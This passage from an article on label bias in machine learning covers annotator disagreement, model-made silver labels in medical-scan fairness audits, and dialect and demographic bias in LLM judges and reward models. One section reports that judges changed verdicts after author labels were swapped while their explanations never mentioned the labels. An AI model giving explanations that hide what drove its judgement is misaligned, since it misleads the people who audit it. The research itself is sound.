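The descriptive labels contained more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same answers. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For meals, 37.8% of items received significantly different labels, and this rose to 63.3% among items on which descriptive annotators often disagreed. Telling descriptive annotators the purpose, such as deciding whether the clothes could be worn in an office,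 didn't remove the difference.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a wrong verdict could harm someone, whereas a wrong description is merely inaccurate. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

Models trained on descriptive labels were also harsher, wrongly reporting violations more often than models trained on normative labels. Overall, using descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% random errors to the training labels. For comments, training a small language model on normative labels instead improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model trained on descriptive labels improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

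These comparisons used normative labels as the correct answers, which favours models trained on the same kind of label. Using them is reasonable if Y* is the verdict people would reach when applying the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to judge the facts or the violation first.

Under a stricter definition of Y*, a lenient answer can be wrong. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined labels for computer-written summaries, which count as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. Annotators who gave one verdict per summary often seemed to accept summaries that were mostly right. A reviewer checked 78 sentences that five language models had all flagged in accepted summaries and found that 61 were unsupported.

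Harshness alone isn't label bias, since it can affect everyone equally. But the meal results suggest that it can be worse for borderline cases, so a group whose clothes or comments are more often borderline could suffer more from it. In a preliminary check on comments, the descriptive and normative models' violation rates differed by 14.6% for comments mentioning women and 13.5% for comments mentioning men. The gap between those two figures is too small to show much.

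### What to do when no fact settles the answer

A written policy sometimes settles whether a comment breaks the rules. But policies often use words such as "offensive", and careful annotators still disagree. The developer then has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

Keeping the majority vote gives everyone one standard that is easy to explain and enforce, but the result depends on who is in the pool. If a quarter of annotators read a phrase as friendly and the rest read it as an insult, a majority of a random panel of five will call it friendly only about 10% of the time. Adding more annotators from the same pool makes the minority reading even less likely to be chosen, although the people who hold it may be the ones who use the phrase.

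A developer can instead train a model to predict how each annotator would answer. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) does this for hate speech and toxicity, using details such as annotators' age, race, education and politics. This keeps minority views in the data, but it needs many answers from each person, and the researchers dropped anyone with fewer than 20 labels. A platform still has to decide whether to remove a comment, and an accurate model of a prejudiced annotator will reproduce the prejudice.

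Another option is to decide whose judgement counts. Suvarna and colleagues treat the judgements of the group a post is about as correct. This makes sense for the question they asked, because members should know better than outsiders what their group finds toxic. But members also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women about posts containing slurs that some members of their communities have reclaimed. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

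Those figures come from 21 annotators. The researchers recruited them through networks for people working in AI and didn't train them, so they may not represent the wider communities. The figures are still some evidence against treating a few members' answers as the view of a whole group. In interviews, annotators attributed their different readings to their own experiences. The posts also gave little information about who was speaking, which even a member of the group may need to know to tell a friendly use from a hostile one.

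Developers can also report results separately for each group of annotators instead of choosing a single standard. In the ModelCitizens data, a detector that matched the targeted groups' verdicts perfectly would score only 72.5% against the outsiders' verdicts, a gap that readers couldn't see from a single accuracy figure. But reporting several scores doesn't settle which posts a platform should remove, and a company could advertise whichever score looks best.

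Group averages can also conceal differences. In one large hate speech dataset, average scores were almost the same for white annotators (0.07) and non-white annotators (0.03), on a scale where scores typically varied by about 2.3. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the scale already adjusts for how severe each annotator is. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which analyzes the dataset, instead looks for differences in which content each group associates with hate speech. Annotators can also differ by age. *Who and What?* (2026) found that hateful words influenced older annotators' choices more than younger annotators' choices.

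Chew and colleagues offer a way to choose between these options by measuring where disagreement comes from. For tasks without a single true answer, they write annotator i's own truth about item j as

μ<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>,

where μ<sub>j</sub> is the shared interpretation and δ<sub>ij</sub> is that annotator's stable departure from it. To estimate how much these departures matter, annotators review each other's answers, and a statistical model separates the variation due to items, reviewers and particular pairs of people. If some items confuse everyone but annotators otherwise behave alike, a single consensus label is defensible, and clearer instructions may help. If the variation follows particular people and pairs, Chew and colleagues recommend keeping the different answers and testing models against each set of views.

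Chew and colleagues tried this on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Variation between annotators (a standard deviation of 1.08) was slightly larger than variation between items (0.97), and variation between particular pairs of annotators was 0.48. They conclude that the task is closer to having a separate truth for each person than a single shared one. With only four annotators and the first two figures so close, a mixture of individual and shared truths seems at least as good a description.

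The method also doesn't distinguish a considered view from a bad habit. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. A prejudice that every annotator shares is even harder to find, because it produces no disagreement to analyze. It becomes part of the consensus, and the model counts an annotator who resists it as wrong. Finding it requires a comparison with something outside the labels, such as Sap and colleagues' experiment with information about the author, or the recordings that revealed the Indian transcribers' corrections.

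## What if the list of correct answers was itself produced by a model?

Expert labels are expensive. To label one neck scan, an expert has to draw around the bones and discs on a dozen or more image slices. Developers therefore often have experts label part of a dataset (the gold labels) and a model label the rest (the silver labels).

*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) describes a typical case. CSpineSeg is a public collection of 1,255 neck MRI scans from Duke University. For about 40% of them, a researcher without medical training drafted the outlines and a radiologist corrected them. The dataset's creators then trained a model on the corrected outlines and used it to outline the remaining scans, but nobody reviewed the model's work.

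### Scoring one model against another

A score against silver labels measures how often two models agree, which can be higher or lower than the accuracy of either. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them if their mistakes are unrelated (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%), and on all of them if they make the same mistakes. Grading one against the other could therefore understate its accuracy by 8 percentage points or overstate it by 10.

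Two studies of medical scans show how model-produced reference labels can distort a fairness audit in opposite directions. Both use the Dice score, which is twice the volume two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

*Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used MAMA-MIA, a collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 cancer patients. Each scan has two outlines of the tumor, one from a panel of 16 radiologists and one from a model trained on outside data. The paper compared the two using the Dice score, which measures how much they overlap. The model's outlines were less accurate for younger patients, with an average score of 0.81 for patients up to about 40 and 0.86 for those over 55.

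In a second paper, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), the same researchers trained a new model on gold labels from equal numbers of patients in three age groups. They scored its predictions against both the gold and the silver labels. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 0.040 against the gold labels and 0.056, or 40% larger, against the silver ones. The silver labels were worse for younger patients, so they made the model look worse for those patients than it was.

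A model trained on the silver labels and tested against the gold ones had an age gap of 0.066, which was 66% wider than that of the model trained on gold labels. Scores fell for both the youngest and the oldest patients, but about twice as much for the youngest.

The 40% figure comes from comparing the same predictions with two sets of labels, so differences between training runs can't explain it. The 66% figure is less certain because it comes from comparing two separately trained models. In another experiment, the researchers replaced older patients' gold labels with silver ones only where the two closely matched. This should have changed little, but the gap rose from 0.040 to 0.057. The researchers treated that rise as unimportant, but if it was due to chance, some of the rise to 0.066 could be too.

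### A smaller gap that looks more certain

In the neck-spine study, Juni and colleagues trained a model on 318 scans with gold labels and 480 with silver labels, then tested it on 76 scans with gold labels. Each scan in CSpineSeg has only one kind of label, so they trained another model on gold labels alone and used it to create silver labels for the 76 test scans. The main model's predictions scored 0.897 against the experts' labels and 0.973 against the other model's labels.

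The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they tended to make the same mistakes. The dataset's original silver labels seem to have had the same effect. The model scored 0.947 on the full test set of 228 scans, which mixed both kinds of label. That implies an average of about 0.972 on the 152 scans with silver labels. Some of the difference between that average and the expert score may reflect inconsistency in the hand-drawn outlines, which even a perfect model would not match exactly.

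| | Breast MRI | Neck-spine MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of the model that wrote the silver labels | Outside data | Expert labels from the same dataset |
| Average score against gold labels | 0.745 | 0.897 |
| Average score against silver labels | 0.718 | 0.973 |
| Age gap against gold labels | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Age gap against silver labels | 0.056 | 0.006 |

(The age gaps are differences between group means in the breast study and between group medians in the spine study.)

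The silver labels made the age gap in the spine study smaller, but they also made it statistically significant. Juni and colleagues ran 63 tests for differences by sex, race and age, and corrected the results for the number of tests. None was significant against the gold labels, but 11 were significant against the silver labels, all comparisons by age.

They attribute the change to a narrower spread of scores within each group, where the standard deviation fell about fourfold, from 0.058 to 0.014. When the scores within each group are almost identical, even a trivial difference between age groups can become statistically significant. For example, a 1 cm difference in average height between two groups is hard to detect if people within each group vary by 10 cm, but easy if they vary by only 2 mm.

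This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in the published figures the age gap shrank slightly more than the spread did. The main test also uses only the order of the scores, so its result wouldn't change if every difference shrank equally. The order must have followed age more closely under the silver labels, perhaps because they removed irregular differences between the experts' outlines and the model's.

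The change from 0 to 11 also overstates the difference, because the 11 tests measure much the same age pattern in slightly different ways. Even against the gold labels, the main age comparison had a p-value of about 0.03 before correction, which would have been significant if it had been the only test. Juni and colleagues think the pattern is real, since the model scored lowest on the oldest patients with both sets of labels and necks degenerate with age. But the model scored above 0.97 for every age group against the silver labels, so an auditor who reported only statistical significance could have called it unfair over a difference too small to matter to patients.

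### When more bad labels make a model look fairer

The breast study showed that a new model can learn the mistakes in its training labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects an audit by deliberately corrupting labels. They took 30,000 face images with outlines and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women but none of the men. They then trained models on the corrupted data and scored them against both the corrupted and the original outlines. The score was the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

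| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Measured gap, corrupted labels | True gap, original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 10.0% | 17.0% |

An auditor with only the corrupted labels would conclude that the model had become slightly fairer, although the true gap had tripled. This is probably because the model trained on the 50% mixture still drew most women's outlines at nearly full size, so it scored badly against the shrunken labels. At 75%, the model had learned to draw smaller outlines, which matched most of the labels but not the faces.

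Enlarging half of the outlines also exaggerated the gap, which was measured at 8.3% when its true value was 1.7%. In the table, shrinking half of the outlines overstated the gap too, although Parikh and colleagues conclude that enlarged outlines overstate it and shrunken ones understate it. The direction of the error therefore also depends on how many labels are wrong and how thoroughly the model has learned the mistake.

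### How prejudice passes from raters to a judge

Developers also use language models to grade text, for example to decide which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. Some of these judges are general-purpose models that receive written instructions. Others are reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to give each reply a score. Developers use those scores to train chatbots, so a biased judge can change what a chatbot writes as well as the grade it gets.

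Developers usually check a judge by comparing it with people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Several people rate each item in a sample, the developer combines each item's ratings into one gold label, and the judge that agrees with these labels most often is considered the best.

This procedure can pass on the raters' prejudice because, as with the hiring files, a judge that copies their mistakes scores higher than one that avoids them. If the raters wrongly call polite replies in a minority dialect rude, and a company chooses the judge that copies them, that judge will apply their prejudice to every reply it grades. A chatbot trained to score well with that judge will then tend to avoid the dialect.

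*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for such a bias. The study took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and used grammar and spelling rules to convert the texts into African American English. Every model then picked the preferred reply less often. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

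The rules may have caused part of this drop by producing unnatural text. All 17 models gave lower scores to the converted replies than to the originals. But when Mire and colleagues tested 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six models clearly favored mainstream English, while nine favored African American English. In those pairs, the African American English text was the original and the mainstream version was the translation. The models may therefore have penalized translated text as well as dialect. (The second test also gave the models no prompt, which is not how developers normally use them.)

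Some of the "correct" answers in the first test did not come from people either. For these, the benchmark's creators assumed that a stronger model's reply was better than a weaker model's. Mire and colleagues also note that little is known about who supplied the human preferences behind most reward models, so the bias can't easily be traced to particular raters.

A judge's bias can also depend on whether it sees texts separately or side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated the African American English versions more negatively, and the difference was larger when the models saw both versions together. Many judges compare two replies, so testing them on one text at a time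 could understate their bias.

### Adding a sentence about race or sex

Researchers can add information about the author instead of changing the dialect, and see whether the verdict changes. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of replies in which people had chosen the better one. They put a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" at the start of the better reply and counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table shows six of the 18 judges.

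| Judge | Accuracy before the change, race test | Correct verdicts lost, gender | Correct verdicts lost, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.2% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 8.9% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 92.6% | 18.9% | 25.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 87.9% | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 86.5% | 32.5% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 83.8% | 33.5% | 55.0% |

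The first two reward models were about equally accurate, but the second lost nearly twice as many correct verdicts in the race test. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

The percentages aren't a pure measure of prejudice. Only the better reply received the extra sentence, and an irrelevant opening could lower a reply's score whatever it said about the author. The test might also understate bias, because Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs for which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still chose the better reply after the change. If that model had the same bias as the judges, this step would have removed some of the cases that revealed it.

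In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by labelling both replies and then swapping the labels. For example, they told a judge that an educated person had written the first reply and an uneducated person the second, then reversed the two. All six judges changed some of their verdicts after the swap. The effects were particularly strong for labels giving the author's education or the date of the text. However, they used only 100 pairs from each of two datasets.

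When prompted to explain their verdicts, the judges rarely mentioned the labels. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku chose between pieces of creative writing labelled as written in 1950 or 2025. Swapping the dates changed how often it chose the first piece by 71 percentage points, yet none of its explanations mentioned the date. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to check it for bias.

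A model used as a judge might also favor its own writing, a tendency found in earlier research. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) used GPT-5-mini both to write reports on racial disparities in California sentencing and to grade them, but the model's grades were slightly lower overall than those of human evaluators. The largest difference was in how well the reports explained the limits of their data, which the model graded at 0.75 and the human evaluators at 0.94.

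### When more than one rating is defensible

Careful raters can disagree, and a single rater can think that two answers are reasonable. Most rating forms still require one choice, and Guerdan and colleagues show that this requirement can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge.

Suppose a rater and a judge would both accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" as a reasonable label for each of 100 replies. When they have to choose one, the rater always picks "not toxic" and the judge always picks "toxic", so their labels never match even though they interpret the replies the same way. A second judge that rates all 100 replies as clearly harmless would match the rater every time. But a platform that wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs the first judge.

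The forced choices don't contain enough information to correct this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' single choices don't show which answers they considered reasonable, unless the instructions say how to choose when several seem reasonable. They compared methods for choosing a judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by a method that allows several answers.

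That figure depends on an assumption about which other answers people would have accepted. The existing datasets recorded only each person's single choice, so the researchers had to simulate the other acceptable answers, using a range based on how the language models behaved. In simulations where people rarely accepted a second answer, one standard method did almost as well as the new one. It compared the judge with the full distribution of human ratings instead of the majority vote.

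Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do with borderline items, for instance by adding a "maybe" option or letting them select every answer they find reasonable. A developer who already has single-choice ratings can have a small sample of items rated both ways. In their experiments, 100 items rated both ways were nearly as useful as complete data. These changes help a developer find the judge that best reproduces human ratings, but that judge will still reproduce any prejudice the raters share.

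### The case for model labels

Many projects can't afford enough human labels. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), which tests 17 language models on hate speech in Bangla, describes human annotation as slow, expensive and often inconsistent. Bangla also has few expert annotators, so a project that doesn't use model labels may end up with a much smaller dataset. For relatively objective tasks, such as finding names in a text, *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites studies in which language models matched or outperformed crowd workers.

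Models can also be easier to audit than people. A developer can change a name or dialect in thousands of texts and have a model label them again, much as Collier did with the admissions program at St George's, whereas paying human raters to label everything twice would be costly. But a model's consistency doesn't make its labels correct, because it can apply the same prejudice to every text. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, concludes that people need to check model labels, though it acknowledges that human judgment is biased too.

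*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) uses a benchmark scored mostly by a model. Senior engineers scored the quality of code in 15 software directories. Wahi then adjusted a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, on a five-point scale, and used it to score another 39 directories. The paper argues against giving language models the final say in evaluation, but the alternative was to have no benchmark. Because Wahi reports where each set of scores came from, readers can see that agreement with this benchmark mostly means agreement with a model.

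### Checking the labels before relying on them

Juni and colleagues recommend that dataset creators state which labels came from experts (gold) and which from a model (silver), and that anyone making a fairness claim state which kind they used. Without this information, a developer can't score a system on the expert labels alone. The researchers also suggest that if a system's scores are much higher and much less spread out against silver labels than against gold ones, the model that wrote the silver labels is probably too similar to the system for the test to be independent.

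High overall accuracy is not enough to show that a model can replace annotators, because a model that labels every comment harmless is usually right if few comments are hateful. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) therefore recommends using a gold sample to measure errors for each type of answer and to check how those errors would change the study's conclusions. To find label bias, a developer would also need to compare the errors across groups.

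Asking the model a narrower question can make its labels easier to check. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tests how language models treat two equally qualified candidates from different groups. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, records only which candidate a reply favors, if either, rather than deciding whether the reply is fair. A person can check that label by reading the reply. However, the judge's instructions identify which candidate belongs to the historically advantaged group, and the paper acknowledges that this could influence how the judge reads the reply.

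Most of these checks need a gold sample with enough people from each group. The neck-spine study had only about 20 Black patients among its 76 expert-labelled test scans, too few to reveal much about race. If a model failed on four of 20 scans, its 20% failure rate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. When expert time is limited, a developer could have experts label more test scans from smaller groups and leave more of the training scans to a model. If the silver labels then made the system worse for one group, the test would be more likely to show it.

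## Can label bias be detected and repaired without the true answers?

Many organizations have no expert labels, only their own files. As an earlier example showed, two firms can have identical totals even though only one has biased labels. Adding details about each applicant may not help, as another pair of invented firms shows. Each firm has 200 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, and half of each group scored high on a test. In group A, both firms' files correctly list 80 of the 100 high scorers and 20 of the 100 low scorers as suited to the job. The tables describe group B.

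| First firm, group B | Applicants | Truly suited | Recorded as suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| High test score | 100 | 80 | 56 |
| Low test score | 100 | 20 | 14 |

| Second firm, group B | Applicants | Truly suited | Recorded as suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| High test score | 100 | 56 | 56 |
| Low test score | 100 | 14 | 14 |

At the first firm, the groups are equally suited, and managers wrongly rejected 30% of the suited people in B. At the second firm, managers judged everyone correctly and fewer people in B are suited, perhaps because the job needs a skill that the test doesn't measure. The last columns of the two tables are the same, so any program that reads only the files must give the same answer for both firms.

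Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) draw the same conclusion in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, because label bias is defined in terms of what the labels were meant to measure, which the dataset doesn't contain. An analyst can still calculate how many hidden errors would overturn a finding, as Fogliato and colleagues did for COMPAS, but can't determine whether those errors exist.

### Which files could label bias have produced?

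The files can sometimes rule out a particular story about how they went wrong. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, imagine a fair world whose labels somebody then corrupted. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. Let ρ be the share of a group's true positives that the files record as negative, and σ the share of its true negatives that they record as positive. For people in that group with details x,

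P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − ρ)·P(Y* = 1 | x) + σ·(1 − P(Y* = 1 | x)).

The recorded rate must therefore lie between σ and 1 − ρ. If managers wrongly reject 30% of a group's suited people, no kind of applicant in that group can have a recorded rate above 70%. Recorded rates close to 0% or 100% are evidence against this kind of label bias.

Favier and colleagues apply this to two small invented datasets. The table shows the share of people with a positive label.

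| Highest degree | First dataset, men | First dataset, women | Second dataset, men | Second dataset, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Master's | 75% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Everyone | 71% | 27% | 56% | 44% |

Suppose first that men and women would have equal overall rates in the fair world. In the first dataset, men's recorded rates range from 0% to 100%, so all their labels must be correct (unless every one is reversed) and their true rate is 71%. Women with doctorates have a recorded rate of 67%, so bias can have removed at most a third of women's positive labels, and women's true rate is at most 41%. Label bias therefore can't have produced this dataset from equal groups. It could have produced the second dataset, which is consistent with any shared true rate from 33% to 67%.

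Now suppose instead that men and women with the same degree would have equal rates. The conclusions swap. In the first dataset, women's rate is two-thirds of men's at every degree, which is what losing a third of women's positive labels would produce. In the second, the sexes have equal rates at two degrees and different rates at the third, and errors that depend only on sex and true label can't do that. (Favier and colleagues call this second assumption "We're All Equal", a name that Friedler and colleagues used for something closer to the first.)

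So the test needs an assumption about the fair world that doesn't come from the data. The files of both invented firms pass both versions of the test, even though the second firm's labels are all correct. A pass shows only that label bias could explain the files.

A failure is more informative, but it depends on knowing the exact rate for every kind of applicant. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious obstacle with real data and that their strictest conditions are unrealistic. A failure also does not rule out other kinds of label bias, such as managers penalizing only women with career breaks.

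### What a small expert sample adds

Rechecking a small sample of cases makes it easy to tell the two firms apart. Each firm's files list 130 people in group B as unsuited, but 30 of them are in fact suited at the first firm and none are at the second. If experts carefully reassessed 40 of the 130, chosen at random, they would find, on average, about nine suited people at the first firm and none at the second. Rechecking some of group A's rejected applicants would also help, because an equal error rate in that group would suggest general carelessness instead of label bias.

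The experts will confirm the original managers' mistakes unless they have better information, or at least more time and less prejudice.

Bakalar and colleagues describe how Facebook checked the people who label posts. Experts in the written policy judged some of the same posts, and their verdicts served as the truth. A simple comparison of the labellers' error rates across groups can mislead, because those rates depend partly on how many of each group's posts are easy to judge. For example, a group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate however harshly labellers treat its borderline posts.

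Bakalar and colleagues therefore estimate how sure labellers need to be before they call a post a violation. They use signal detection theory, a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence about each item and says "yes" if it passes a threshold. The model assumes that the evidence for harmless posts and for violating posts follows two bell curves of equal width. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, and let FPR and FNR be the labellers' false positive and false negative rates. The position of the threshold, t, and the distance between the two curves, d, are then

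t = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − FPR) and d = t − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(FNR).

If a share π of the group's posts break the policy, a post exactly at the threshold is a violation with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π)·exp(d²/2 − t·d)).

For example, suppose labellers wrongly flag 16% of harmless posts and miss 16% of violations in both groups. Then t = 1 and d = 2, the exponential equals 1, and the probability equals π. Suppose also that half of one group's posts are violations but only a fifth of the other's. Labellers then flag the first group's posts when they are at least 50% likely to be violations and the second group's when they are at least 20% likely, a difference that comparing error rates would not reveal.

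Whether this counts as bias is debatable. The labellers in the example respond to the same evidence in the same way for both groups. They would have to require stronger evidence for the group that breaks the rules less often to make the two probabilities equal. Bakalar and colleagues would call the current labels unfair if mistakes are equally harmful in both groups, but someone who thinks labellers should ignore group membership might not.

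The model also fits badly when some posts are obviously fine, some are obvious violations and others are ambiguous. It can miss prejudice that takes the form of carelessness, because d falls both when labellers rush through one group's posts and when those posts are harder to judge.

### Judging people on cases they never saw

Sometimes the experts' cases and the original decisions don't overlap. A company might have thousands of past decisions by each recruiter, plus a few hundred different applications that a senior panel assessed without time pressure. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) proposes a way to connect the two sets that uses models' tendency to copy the prejudices in their training data.

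1. For each recruiter, train a model to predict that recruiter's past decisions.
2. Adjust the models' cutoffs for each group so that the number of people a model approves, divided by the number its recruiter approved, is the same for every model. This is meant to remove distortions that came from training instead of from the recruiter.
3. Have each model make decisions on the panel's applications, to estimate what the recruiter would have done.
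4. Compare those decisions with the panel's. The difference between the groups' true positive rates is the estimate of the recruiter's bias.

The method can detect a prejudice that all the recruiters share because it doesn't treat their majority view as the truth. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed the alternatives they tested, across several kinds of bias and data.

Their proofs require a correctly specified model of each decision-maker, but in practice these models are imperfect. Suppose a recruiter approves 80% of suited men and 60% of suited women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The model approves 90% of the people the recruiter would approve and 10% of those the recruiter would reject, whether or not they are suited. It then approves 74% of suited men and 58% of suited women, so the estimated gap is 16 points. The model could overstate or understate the gap by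 more than this if the recruiter relied on something that isn't in the files, such as how an interview went.

A small panel sample adds uncertainty. If the panel judged 150 men and 150 women and found 30% of each suited, each true positive rate would be calculated from 45 people. The estimated gap of 16 points would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so the company couldn't be confident that this recruiter was biased.

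An organization that finds biased labellers can try to correct their bias. Bakalar and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people change their thresholds when they have an incentive to, and suggest reviewing the company's guidelines for labellers and how it recruits them. These steps help with future labels, and researchers have proposed several statistical repairs for existing ones.

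### Giving some records more weight

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, leave every label unchanged but adjust how much each record counts in training. They assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness condition chosen by the developer, such as equal positive rates across groups, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a certain amount of bias allows. The second assumption describes a labeller who tries to be accurate but has a prejudice. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

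From these assumptions they derive

P(Y* = y | x) ∝ P(Y = y | x)·exp(Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub>·c<sub>k</sub>(x, y)),

where c<sub>k</sub> is a function that expresses the k-th fairness condition and λ<sub>k</sub> is the strength of the correction. For equal positive rates and one disadvantaged group, the formula leads to simple weights. A positive record from that group gets weight e<sup>λ</sup>/(1 + e<sup>λ</sup>) and a negative one gets 1/(1 + e<sup>λ</sup>), while everyone else's records get one half. The right λ is unknown, so the developer starts at zero, trains a model and checks how often it selects people from the group. If it selects too few, the developer raises λ and trains again, and repeats this until the rates are equal.

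The weights multiply the group's odds of a positive label by e<sup>λ</sup>, regardless of a person's other details. At the two invented firms, group B reaches the same overall rate as group A when its positive records count 2.2 times as much as its negative ones.

| Chance of being suited, group B | Files of both firms | After reweighting | Truth, first firm | Truth, second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
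| High test score | 56% | 74% | 80% | 56% |
| Low test score | 14% | 26% | 20% | 14% |

At the second firm, reweighting replaces correct probabilities with wrong ones, because the groups do differ. At the first firm, the groups are equal, as the method assumes, and the overall rate is right, but high scorers are still rated too low and low scorers too high. The managers there wrongly rejected the same share of suited people at every test score, whereas Jiang and Nachum's formula fits a labeller who lowers the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group, which changes the probability most for borderline people.

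It also fits a form of selection bias. If a clerk lost some of the files of suited people in group B, the odds of "suited" among the remaining files would fall by the same factor at every test score. Favier and colleagues show that an older reweighting method, by Kamiran and Calders, corrects one case of selection bias. They point out that in simulations by Wick and colleagues, this method dealt with selection bias but not label bias. In Favier and colleagues' own simulations, the results were disappointing for both, and they could not fully explain why.

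Jiang and Nachum tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2", then set the method to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true share. Accuracy on the correct labels was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without any correction and 97.9% for a model trained on correct labels. The improvement is large, but the researchers knew the true share, whereas a firm doesn't know what share of group B is suited. Assuming that it equals group A's share presupposes the answer to the question in dispute. In the audit study, the shares were equal because the fictitious applicants were designed that way. The minimax method of 2026 also needs an assumption about how the labels went wrong.

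### Deleting suspicious labels

Another approach looks for individual labels that seem wrong and removes them. Confident learning, a widely used method for cleaning data, trains a model on the recorded labels and then searches for cases where the model confidently predicts a different label. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true answer. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) allows the chance of an error to depend on the person's group as well, and cleans each group's data separately.

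1. Train one model per group, and use it to predict the chance of a positive label for people it wasn't trained on.
2. In each group, calculate the average prediction among people recorded as positive and the average among people recorded as negative.
3. Delete the records of people labelled negative whose prediction is at least as high as the first average, and of people labelled positive whose prediction is at or below the second.

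Separate models for each group matter because a joint model mostly learns the larger group's pattern. Li and colleagues simulated 10,000 people, 30% of them in a minority group. They recorded 40% of the minority's positives as negative, 20% of the majority's negatives as positive, and 5% of the remaining labels incorrectly. The decoupled method found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did and deleted fewer correct ones. Ordinary confident learning left a higher rate of missed positives in the minority's labels than deleting records at random did.

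The simulated positives and negatives were well separated, so a person's details nearly determined the true answer. The invented firms show what can happen when a person's details are less informative. For group B, the average prediction is 48% for people recorded as suited and 28% for those recorded as unsuited. The method therefore deletes all 44 high scorers recorded as unsuited and all 14 low scorers recorded as suited. At the first firm, these 58 deletions remove 24 of the 30 wrong labels, along with 34 correct ones. At the second firm, all 58 deleted labels are correct. The method also deletes 40 correct labels from group A at both firms. It cannot distinguish a mislabelled person from an unusual one, such as a good worker with a low test score.

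It also misses mistakes that follow a pattern. If managers rejected every woman who was suited to the job but had a career break, the women's model would learn to reject such women too, and its predictions would match the labels. Li and colleagues do not address errors that depend on other details, which they leave to future work.

They also tested the method on real hate speech data, using posts aimed at young adults and at seniors. The labels to be cleaned were answers to a single question about whether a post was hate speech. The better labels came from an eight-dimension measure whose creators had removed inconsistent raters. The decoupled method found more of the disagreements between the two sets of labels than ordinary confident learning did, with about the same share of false alarms. This test is more realistic than a simulation, but removing inconsistent raters wouldn't remove a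 prejudice that raters hold consistently.

### Buying more labels from the same source

When a model performs badly for one group, developers often collect more data about that group. Labels cost money, so they often use active learning, in which the model helps choose which cases people should label next. Some versions are designed to improve fairness as well as accuracy, for example by taking more cases from whichever group the model serves worse.

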